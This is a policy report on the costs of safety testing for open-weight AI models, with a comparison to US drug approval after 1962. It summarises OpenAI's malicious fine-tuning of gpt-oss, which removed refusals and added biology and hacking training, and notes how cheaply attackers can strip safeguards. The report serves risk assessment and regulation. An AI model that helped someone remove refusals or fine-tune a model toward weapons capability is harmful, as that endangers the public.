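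A hosted model that could help build a weapon might still be reasonably safe to sell if its safeguards work. An open-weight developer can't rely on safeguards, because skilled users can strip them out and share the altered model with people who lack the skill to do it themselves. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend a lower capability threshold for open release than for hosting. They also recommend that developers test for the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

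Open-weight developers have one argument for lighter testing, which is that a new model adds little danger if the public can already download an equally capable one. Tse and colleagues call the added danger "marginal risk" and would require only simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier. But a series of releases can each add a little risk and together add a lot. Developers could also cite one careless release to justify every later release.

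### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become in the hands of a capable attacker. Five of its researchers describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss as such an attacker might, which they called malicious fine-tuning.

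The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it refused almost none of them. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and had it practice on specialist questions and on laboratory protocols with deliberate errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

They compared the results with three Chinese open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own o3. The comparison with o3 mattered most, because OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats.

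The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on a test of tacit biological knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology, but on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. In cybersecurity, the fine-tuning barely helped, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add a small amount of biological risk, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

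The comparison with the Chinese models was probably cautious, because the researchers did not fine-tune those models and so underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The comparison with o3 is less reliable, because a better attacker might have got more out of the model the researchers did fine-tune. They acknowledge that their training sets were small and their software tools simple, and that they did not restore biology documents that OpenAI had removed from the original training data. The result is also only as reassuring as OpenAI's assessment of o3, and by then o3 was outperforming most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions.

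OpenAI has not published what the study cost. The paper has five authors, and its acknowledgments list eight more people who helped with training, designing and running tests, or coordinating outside feedback. Twelve biologists with PhDs provided the human baseline for one new test, which experts built from protocols they had used in their own laboratories. OpenAI imagined an attacker with a computing budget of at least $1 million. If OpenAI spent that much itself, substituting it for the $174,000 allowed for further training in the $3 million package priced earlier would raise the total to about $3.8 million. OpenAI also had things that a small developer could not easily buy, including its in-house training software, private biology datasets and a version of o3 that did not refuse requests.

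Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Cost probably does not fully explain the lack of such reports, since some of the world's largest technology companies develop these models.

### What a small developer could do instead

A small developer could repeat the most productive parts of OpenAI's study. According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. A university group can make both changes to a small model, run published biology tests on the result, and compare its scores with those of models that anyone can already download. If the new model is clearly worse, the group can reasonably argue that releasing it adds little danger.

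Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer might get no credit for showing that somebody else's open model gives the same answers. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in similar form, but only if it is available from "a source other than a foundation model".

The developer could also try to keep the model from learning dangerous material. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested this with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, *Deep Ignorance*, 2025). They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their strongest filter removed every document with at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version passed some of the suspect documents to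 a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones.

The filtered models performed much worse on the targeted biology but as well as the other models on unrelated tasks. They also withstood retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as the best defences that developers add after training withstood.

The computing was inexpensive. By the formula used earlier for DeepSeek's V3, training one of these models on 550 billion tokens takes about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, or $47,000 at the November price. Filtering took a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, which would cost about $8,500, or about 18% of the estimated cost of training one model. O'Brien and colleagues put filtering at less than 1% of the calculations used in training. Filtering's share of the cost should fall for larger models trained on the same text, because the developer only has to filter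 the text once.

However, seven of the study's ten authors worked at the UK institute and three at EleutherAI, so a group of EleutherAI's size might not have managed the project alone.

Filtering is also a safeguard that does not prove a model is safe. Retraining one of these models on 300 million tokens costs an attacker about $25 at the prices above, so the main obstacle may be finding suitable text. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds through a web search. OpenAI found that roughly halving some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss made no noticeable difference to its biology scores, which suggests that partial filtering may achieve little.

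The low price of an attack also helps honest developers, because a small group could try a hundred attacks of that size on its own model for about $2,500. The critics' claim that open-weight developers cannot afford worst-case testing is therefore weak for small models, which take far less computing to test than OpenAI needed.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, shows what a larger open developer can afford. It had roughly 200 staff in early 2026, according to GeekWire, and a $152 million project with partners including Nvidia. The $3.8 million package would take 2.5% of that sum. Keeping skilled people may be harder than paying for the package. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* reports that Microsoft hired Ai2's former chief executive and the researcher who led its OLMo language model. Some Ai2 releases would probably need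 only a screening test instead of the package. For example, the five models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, published on 30 November 2026, have at most 2.7 billion parameters and are meant for research on modest computers.

Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.ai first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model, then gave wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This let the company find problems while it could still fix them. Z.ai could also charge for access before it published the weights, which a non-profit with no hosted service could not do.

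### Who answers for a modified model

In the EU, a startup that adapts an open-weight model usually does not take on the original developer's duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate that compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to the law firm Freshfields.

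At the November price, reaching those fallback thresholds costs about $6.8 million and $68,000 in computing. A startup could easily spend $68,000 on fine-tuning, but it would then mainly have to document its work, because the original model was not in the systemic-risk category. Few startups would spend $6.8 million adapting someone else's model.

Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that even above the threshold, the company's duties cover only its modification. This limit works well for paperwork, since the company can describe the data it added. It is harder to apply to dangerous capabilities, because nobody can test a modification separately from the model. A company above the threshold might therefore still have to test the whole model.

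The rule protects startups but does little to cover dangerous modifications. Someone can remove a model's refusals with a tiny fraction of the original compute, without becoming a provider under the rule. Only the original developer then has a duty to consider what such people might do, which gives it another reason to test for the worst case before release.

The FRONTIER Act is less clear. A startup that fine-tuned an open model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP might have to publish a transparency report if officials counted the original developer's computing as the startup's own. It would not have to do testing, which the act requires only of large developers.

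The U.S. House of Representatives text of the bill also lists "releasing a model weight" among the changes that can count as a "substantial modification" if they make a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. A company that had tested a model for use on its own servers might have to assess it again before publishing the weights. This is sensible, because the earlier tests may have relied on filters that people running the model themselves could remove. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write regulations setting the exact criteria.

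An emergency order against the original developer could also hurt a startup. By default, the order covers fine-tuned versions of the suspended model, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. An independent startup could probably legally keep using its copy, although the bill does not settle this explicitly. The startup's customers might not want to take the risk, since the penalty for violating an order is up to $10 million a day.

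### Universities and biology models

Most university laboratories train models far below any of these thresholds. A laboratory with $205,000 for computing can reach about 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the American threshold. Testing rules could affect universities more through their use of other developers' weights. Researchers often need a model's parameters to study how it works, and few universities can afford to train a model near the frontier. If testing rules led companies to stop publishing weights, academic research would suffer even though the rules did not apply to universities.

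Specialised biology models can be dangerous even when they are small, although larger models are usually more dangerous. Some learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of text, and scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations and design new sequences. The same abilities might help someone make a virus more dangerous.

The Arc Institute, a Californian non-profit, worked with university scientists to build Evo 2, an open-weight DNA model released in February 2025. It has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, which comes to about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the formula used above, or about 2.2% of the American threshold. Because of the risk of misuse, the developers did not train it on viruses that infect humans, animals or plants.

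President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the threshold for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act would not restore the lower threshold, because the bill covers only models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A DNA model would probably be exempt however much computing power was used to train it. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have a similar gap.

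If legislators brought back the 10²³ FLOP threshold and required full testing above it, the critics would have a very strong case. The $3 million testing package would cost about 15 times as much as the computing for a model at the threshold. Even the $36,000 screening test would add 18% to the computing cost, and it would be the wrong test because it consists of tasks for software agents.

An uplift trial with beginners would not suit a DNA model either, because its likely users are trained scientists. Proving that a model can design a dangerous virus might require making one, so testers would have to rely on computer predictions and harmless substitutes. Leaving dangerous viruses out of the training data costs much less, but makes the model less useful to people developing vaccines.

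Universities have some advantages over software startups because many already employ virologists and have committees that review hazardous experiments. Legislators could ask those committees to review a model's training data and release plan. This would cost far less than a trial, but the committees would need people who understand AI.

### Who publishes open weights in 2026

The leading open-weight models no longer come from the small groups that critics often say testing rules would shut out. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 prominent open language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and counted 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026. Chinese models had 1.15 billion, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million, nearly half of the total, and Meta's Llama models had 476 million.

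Download counts include a lot of automated traffic, but well-funded companies also lead in figures on actual use. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (July 2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Tencent and Xiaomi are very large companies, and the other three are younger firms with enough money to train models near the frontier. A $3.8 million testing package would not drive any of them out of the market.

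Small developers still matter, but mostly for adapting models. Hugging Face (2026) found that independent or unaffiliated developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. That figure covers the whole site, whereas Lambert and Brand left out most adapted and repackaged versions. Many of these developers are presumably modifying models that large companies trained. In February 2026, 70% of new adaptations in Lambert and Brand's data were based on Chinese models.

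A testing duty on the original developers of leading models would therefore fall mainly on companies that can pay for it. Small developers would be harmed if those companies responded by keeping their weights private, but that is a different problem from being unable to afford the tests.

American officials would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese company with no business in the United States, while American developers would have to comply with testing rules. A strict American rule could therefore benefit Chinese developers by pushing startups further towards their models, without making those models any safer. Regulators could put pressure on American sites that host the models' weights, but copies would remain available elsewhere.

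Most downloads of open models are of models too small to reach current compute thresholds. About 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 20 trillion tokens would take at most about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eightieth of the American threshold.

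## Testing paid for or shared by the public

A government can relieve small developers by paying for the tests itself. As of late 2026, public bodies give away testing software and some computing time, but they mostly test the leading companies' models. No government appears to offer small developers a free uplift trial, the most expensive part of the testing package priced earlier.

### Government testers in Britain and the United States

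In May 2024, the UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for testing AI models, as a free download. A startup can use it without asking permission or showing anyone its model. Inspect comes with ready-made tests and saves much of the setup work, but the startup still has to pay for the computing and find people skilled at drawing out what a model can do.

The institute also tests models itself. It has more than 100 technical staff, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It can't test every model, so it chooses which to test by estimated risk. A small developer can ask for a test but has no right to one. EleutherAI got a great deal of help from the institute's staff with its data-filtering study, but it got that help as a research partner.

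Evaluators may have little time to test even a leading company's model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time lets evaluators design tests for the particular model and repeat them, but the developer has to assign staff to oversee the work. The paper suggests appointing a liaison. In a twelve-person startup, a full-time liaison would be a twelfth of the staff, even if the test itself were free.

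The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has no permanent leader, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to give it more money. In June, a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The administration has since made plans to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

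Earlier agreements gave the government access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did not cover every frontier company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The center has also tested models from DeepSeek, whose weights it could download. Testing published weights takes none of the developer's time, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release them.

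CAISSI has also stopped publishing its results, so small developers can't use them to compare their models with ones already found to be safe.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed in June 2026, created a separate voluntary scheme for models with advanced hacking skills. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how skilled a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are working on qualifies, and the order sets no minimum size for those who ask. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

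A finding that a startup's model did not qualify would give the startup free evidence that the model is below the threshold, though only for hacking. It is unclear whether a startup could get such a finding in practice. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported in August that the White House had invited Anthropic to discuss the tests and had reportedly invited OpenAI and Google too. The White House still had not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The order also relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the testing would have.

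The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. Because the benchmark is classified, a startup could not run it beforehand or easily dispute the result, and the order provides no way to appeal.

Public bodies can also help produce test questions. In October, the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISSI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), will instead grade models on exclusive data, Kelley reports in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). A startup can run a published benchmark in private, but other developers can train their models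 on the questions, which makes the scores less trustworthy than those from secret questions. A startup can use NIST's secret questions only if NIST agrees to test its model.

### Public computing and European sandboxes

The US National AI Research Resource has lent computing power to several hundred research projects since its pilot began in January 2024. It mainly serves researchers and teachers at universities and non-profits, and startups generally need a federal grant to qualify. California's SB 53 provided for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, which is still only a plan. The group designing it has until 1 January 2027 to report, and its work depends on money from the legislature. In the EU, startups can apply for free time on public supercomputers through a network of "AI Factories".

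None of these programmes supplies a safety test or anyone to run one. They are most useful to developers whose testing costs are mainly for computing, such as university groups that build small scientific models. Hugging Face gives the example of The Well, a benchmark of 16 scientific datasets. Training one model on one dataset takes 12 hours on one H100 chip. Evaluating a new model design on all 16 datasets, with five settings for each, takes 80 such runs, or 960 chip-hours, and costs about $2,400. The Well measures scientific accuracy rather than danger, but developers could use free computing to run a safety test with a similar design.

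The EU's AI Act also provides for regulatory sandboxes, in which a company develops and tests a product under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The Act as adopted required each member state to have at least one by August 2026. Small firms get priority and normally pay nothing. Spain, which started early, chose 12 high-risk AI systems for its first group. A sandbox can help a startup that sells hiring software understand its legal duties, but it does not provide specialists in biological weapons or volunteers for a laboratory trial.

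### Which subsidy removes the barrier

The table uses the $3 million package to show how much each kind of help is worth. It assumes the government pays for one item at a time, for a developer that spent $20.5 million on 10²⁵ FLOP of computing to train a model.

| What the government provides | Saving | Cost left to the developer | Share of training bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $3.0 million | 15% |
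| Testing software | Some staff time, not priced in the package | $3.0 million | 15% |
| Computing for benchmarks and further training | $286,000 | $2.7 million | 13% |
| Skilled elicitation | $500,000 | $2.5 million | 12% |
| Uplift trial and human baseline | $1,985,000 | $1.0 million | 5% |

Governments have so far given developers the most help with software and computing, which reduces testing costs the least. Paying for the work with human participants would remove about two-thirds of the cost. That would still not be enough for a much smaller model, trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, because the remaining tests would cost more than 40% as much as the training. If the government also supplied skilled elicitation, that figure would fall below 20%.

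Instead of running a separate trial for every startup, a government could test the leading models twice a year and publish the results. At $1.9 million per trial, this would cost $3.8 million a year, or 38% of CAISSI's budget. As long as the leading models stayed below the threshold, developers with weaker models could rely on the inexpensive comparison described earlier.

### Four ways to pay

Suppose ten developers, whose revenues total $60 billion, each need the $3 million package in the same year. The next table compares what a startup with $10 million in revenue and an incumbent with $20 billion would pay. In the pooled arrangement, the developers share one uplift trial, which has a group of 77 people for each developer's model and a single comparison group of 76. The trial costs $12,400 per person. The developers split that cost equally, and each pays for its own other tests.

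| Way of paying | Startup | Incumbent | Taxpayers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer pays for its own tests | $3.0 million | $3.0 million | $0 |
| Fee of 0.05% of revenue | $5,000 | $10 million | $0 |
| Taxpayers pay | $0 | $0 | $30 million |
| Pooled trial, equal shares | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $0 |

A fee based on revenue nearly eliminates the startup's bill without spending public money, and drug regulators already waive fees for some small companies. But like the revenue thresholds described earlier, a revenue-based fee would miss a well-funded laboratory with no sales, so a fee based on AI spending might work better.

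Developers might also want influence over the testers they fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, fund them through industry fees and assign them to companies, so that no developer could choose a lenient one. The fees would be opt-in, so if few large companies joined, the clearinghouse would have little money for other companies' tests.

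Funding tests from taxes avoids this dependence and makes the most sense for things that many developers can use, such as benchmarks and trials of the leading models. Using taxes to pay for an incumbent's tests is harder to justify. A government could limit free testing to small developers, but it would then need a size threshold, which creates problems for growing companies.

Pooling cuts the startup's bill by less than a third, because each model still needs its own group of participants. If ten developers instead shared a $1.9 million trial with a single AI group, like Active Site's, each would pay only $190,000. But participants who could use the leading models would probably ignore a startup's weak one, so the trial would provide little information about it.

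A startup might also have to wait for the next pooled trial to begin. If trials started every six months, the average wait would be three months, which would cost a twelve-person startup $900,000 in salaries. That is slightly more than it would save by joining the pool with separate groups. But organising its own trial could easily take longer than the wait, since Active Site's team spent more than a year on theirs.

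Competing companies that share safety information directly also risk violating antitrust law. Ball (2025) argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that they need a government body or other third party as an intermediary. A pooled trial would probably need one too, because the organiser would see unreleased models from several rivals.

Developers can share test results more easily than trials. Hugging Face says that an AI company, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same benchmark on the same model, because most reports give only a final score. The EvalEval Coalition's Every Eval Ever project provides a common format for the detailed records and software that converts Inspect's logs to it. Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result just twice would save more than every method of shortening benchmarks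 combined.

A startup could use these records to compare its model with others, or to see which elicitation methods worked on those models. It would still have to test its own model, since nobody else has results for it. Developers would also have to withhold some records from tests of dangerous skills, because publishing a successful answer about making a weapon would be dangerous.

### Queues and scarce evaluators

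CAISSI's entire budget would pay for only three full packages a year. Kumar and Manning's forecast implies about 21 to 80 new models above 10²⁵ FLOP each year until the end of 2028. Full testing for all of them would cost $63 million to $240 million a year. Running the $36,000 set of agent benchmarks would cost less than $3 million a year, even for 80 models. The center could afford to screen every model this way, but would have to reserve full testing for a few.

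Most of those models will come from companies that can pay for their own tests, so staffing may be a bigger constraint than money. At the package's rate of five elicitation specialists for four months, 21 models would occupy 35 specialists for a year, and 80 models would occupy 133. The British institute is known to have had fewer than 133 technical staff when it tested its first 30 models. A laboratory that tests the most dangerous models first will leave small developers until last. This is sensible for safety if their models are weak, but it harms these developers if they can't release anything before being tested.

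A legislature could shift this risk by setting a deadline after which a developer may release its model even if the laboratory has not finished testing it. The deadline would protect startups from delay, but some models would reach the public untested. A quick screening test could limit that danger by identifying models that should wait for full testing even after the deadline.

Private evaluators could add capacity. Ball proposes that the government authorise several private bodies, which would compete on cost and methods. Developers who chose to join would get protection from some lawsuits. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs) and where Ball was a fellow, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing organisations and letting the government revoke their licences. Competition could reduce fees, but every evaluator would recruit from the same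 small group of specialists, and the best-paid specialists would probably go to the evaluators with the richest clients.

The Federation of American Scientists recommends having research centers that the federal government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess AI models. These centers have secure buildings and cybersecurity experience, and they don't depend on AI developers for money because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They would be able to help with hacking tests sooner than with laboratory trials. The Federation acknowledges that adding an assessor would take more time and resources. For a startup, the delay could matter more than the fee.

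### Rules that wait for automation

A legislature could also delay a testing rule until AI makes the tests cheap. In a LawAI working paper, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) call this an "automatability trigger". Unlike a size exemption, which restricts a rule to companies that can afford it, a trigger is meant to limit the cost for every company. O'Keefe and Frazier say they usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, which makes the proposal interesting as a compromise.

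One example, with figures chosen only for illustration, is a law against exporting certain models' weights without permission. It would cover a model if its training used more than $10 million of computing and if, compared with using the internet, it could either raise a non-expert's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or halve the cost of doing so. The law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify such models. The tool would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of harmless models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and be available to every covered company for at most $10,000 per model. A $10,000 test would add 0.1% to a $10 million training bill, which would remove the critics' objection about cost.

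Some of the work should become cheaper because AI agents can increasingly do much of the elicitation. O'Keefe and Frazier list red-teaming, evaluation, transparency reports and correspondence with regulators among the tasks that suit automation. But a small developer would need access to an AI system that is good at the work and does not refuse dangerous requests. Large developers have versions of their own models like this and may not want to lend them to competitors. The requirement to make the tool available on fair terms addresses this problem if somebody builds it.

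Human trials are much harder to automate. Software can help to recruit participants and analyse results, but it can't shorten eight weeks of laboratory work. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that automation will not remove the cost of tasks that need people or a fixed amount of time. If AI did all the expert elicitation, security work, legal review and repeated tests in the $3 million package, the cost would fall by only 24%, to about $2.3 million. The trial and the human baseline would account for nearly $2 million of that.

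Testers could try replacing beginners with AI agents, but they would first have to check that the agents made the same mistakes as real people. The automated tool in the proposed law would also have to predict the result of a trial without running one. By the rule of three, it would have to correctly flag about 300 dangerous models in a row before officials could be 95% confident that it missed no more than 1% of them. Human trials have identified nowhere near that many. Even the Active Site trial could not settle whether the leading models of 2025 raised beginners' success by 50%.

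The sample law leaves the decision to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion", so a lenient Secretary could accept weaker proof and approve a tool that misses dangerous models. A strict one might never put the law into effect. O'Keefe and Frazier also warn that a malicious developer could use the tool to train a model to engineer pathogens better, by rewarding the model whenever the tool rated it more dangerous.

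O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the more serious risk, which is that dangerous models arrive before the tool does. Until the tool exists, incumbents would be exempt along with startups, even though incumbents' models are the most likely to be dangerous and incumbents can already afford to test by hand. A legislature could avoid this by applying the trigger only to smaller developers. Incumbents would then have to run human trials from the start, and their results would help show whether the automated tool worked.

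## Drug approval in the United States after 1962

Drug regulation is the closest precedent for making a developer prove its case before it can sell a product. An American drug company has to test a new drug in people and persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to accept the results. Congress made this much harder in 1962, and economists have argued ever since about how much the change reduced innovation and whether it favoured large companies.

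### What the 1962 amendments changed

In 1938, Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe, after a liquid medicine for strep throat killed more than 100 people. The medicine contained a chemical used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company had checked its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was toxic. Under the 1938 law, a company had to send the FDA evidence of safety, but it could start selling the drug after 60 days if the FDA had not objected.

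The 1962 amendments followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, mostly outside the United States. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, a 1978 article by Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, describes the main changes. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe. Before testing it in people, they had to submit animal results and a plan for the trials, which the FDA could change. The FDA also had to approve their advertising claims, and they could no longer start selling a drug just because 60 days had passed. The average time to approve a new drug rose from about 7 months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967.

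A rule requiring AI developers to show that a model is below a capability threshold would cover only safety, like the 1938 law. Companies introduced new drugs quickly under that law, but drug testing was much cheaper then. Ruling out a dangerous capability can take a trial with human volunteers, so the burden of an AI rule could be closer to that of the 1962 amendments.

### Fewer new drugs

Far fewer new drugs reached Americans after 1962. Grabowski and colleagues counted new chemical entities, compounds never before sold as drugs.

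| Period | New chemical entities introduced | Their share of drug sales at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 | 20.0% |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | 8.6% |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | 5.5% |

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known study of this decline in 1973. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he modelled how the number of new drugs responded to measures of demand such as prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then forecast how many drugs companies would have introduced after 1962 without the amendments, and attributed the whole shortfall to the new law. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic magazine profile, he concluded that the amendments had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one. He also concluded that patients paid $50 million a year more because fewer drugs competed, and that they suffered a net loss of $300 million to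 $400 million a year from illness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

Peltzman's method could not separate the effect of the amendments from the effects of anything else that changed around 1962. Companies may have already found the easier drugs in the 1950s. Advances in toxicology made safety tests more thorough and more expensive, and companies might have adopted those tests without being told to. Thalidomide also frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that the number of venturesome drugs would have fallen even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

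Some of the missing drugs may also have been ineffective, since the amendments were meant to keep such drugs off the market. Peltzman checked this against ratings by hospitals, state panels and the American Medical Association, which suggested that both before and after 1962, less than 10% of new drugs were ineffective. By 1984, however, the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products it approved between 1938 and 1962 and found 1,051 of them (31%) ineffective. The FDA counted individual products, including combinations of older drugs, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

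Even the harsher figure would account for only about half of the decline. If 31% of the 233 drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 were worthless, excluding them would still have left about 160, compared with the 93 that companies introduced in the next five years. The FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed the same, but experts disagreed about which drugs were important. According to Grabowski and colleagues, most academic lists showed a decline, and so did at least one of the FDA's own earlier rankings.

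### The comparison with Britain

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of the amendments from worldwide changes. British companies had access to the same science, and thalidomide had harmed British families. But Britain did not review the safety of drugs before sale until 1963, and did not require formal proof that they worked until 1971. If research had become harder everywhere, British companies should have suffered about as much as American ones.

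The researchers measured a country's productivity as the number of new chemical entities its laboratories discovered and introduced there per million dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. They assumed spending took five years to produce a drug.

| Years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

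By the late 1960s, productivity had fallen to about 17% of its earlier level in the United States and 35% in Britain. The American decline was therefore about twice as steep. A regression gave a similar answer:

ln(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85D − 0.10T₁ − 0.15T₂

N is the number of new drugs and E is research spending. D is 0 before the amendments and 1 afterwards, while T₁ and T₂ count the years before and after 1960. Grabowski and colleagues set the figure of 0.15 to match the British decline of about 15% a year, rather than estimating it from American data, so that D would capture only what Britain did not share. The coefficient of −0.85 means that the amendments multiplied the research cost of a new drug by e^0.85, or about 2.3. Other versions of the model put the factor as low as 1.8. Regulation accounted for more than a third of the total rise in cost, which is a large effect but much less than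 the whole rise, which Peltzman had attributed to regulation.

Britain is an imperfect comparison. The researchers had only two years of British data from before 1962, so an unusually good or bad year could distort the starting point. British companies also developed drugs for the American market and had to meet American rules there, which would make the amendments look less harmful than they were. Grabowski and colleagues chose assumptions that would lead them to underestimate the amendments' effect, attributing none of the British decline to regulation.

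Britain's later experience supports that conclusion. After Britain began to require proof that drugs worked, its productivity fell by 58% between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, compared with 26% in the United States. But American companies were moving research to Britain in those years, so this comparison is less reliable than the earlier one.

### What happened to small firms

A fall in the number of new drugs does not by itself show entrenchment, because large and small companies could have suffered equally. *Regulation and Firm Size* (Thomas, 1990) tested whether they did by comparing American companies with different research budgets, again using British productivity as the control. Smaller companies suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity" because of FDA regulation. The largest also lost some productivity, but weaker competition apparently raised their sales by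 more than enough to compensate.

Critics of AI testing predict the same effect. However, Thomas's result depends on the same British comparison as the earlier study, and a decline in new drugs from small companies is not entirely harmful. If small companies had sold more of the ineffective drugs, the amendments should have reduced their output more than that of large companies. Changes in research could also have favoured large companies. As toxicology became more complicated, a company with its own specialists would have gained an advantage under any law.

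### How a neutral regulator can favour large firms

Large firms can also gain from the way a regulator makes decisions. In the mathematical model in *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter 2004), large, established companies get faster approvals even though no company has political influence over the regulator and all companies make equally good products.

In Carpenter's model, the regulator cares about its reputation for protecting the public. Recalling a dangerous drug doesn't repair that reputation, because the recall shows everyone that the regulator made a mistake. It therefore treats approval as irreversible, and waiting has value because each month of review provides more evidence. But waiting also hurts the regulator politically, because patients want treatment. The regulator approves a drug when its estimate of the danger falls below a threshold, which is strict at first and becomes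 more lenient as the regulator grows surer of its estimate.

The regulator's uncertainty after reviewing a drug for time t is:

S(t) = 1 / (1/v + t/σ²)

Here v is the regulator's initial uncertainty about a drug's danger, measured as a variance, and σ² describes how noisy the evidence is. A drug's danger depends partly on the drug itself and partly on how careful the company is. The regulator learns about a company from each drug it submits, so v is smaller for a familiar company. In the model, the regulator's uncertainty about a company starts at 1 and falls to 1/(1 + M) after it has approved M of the company's drugs.

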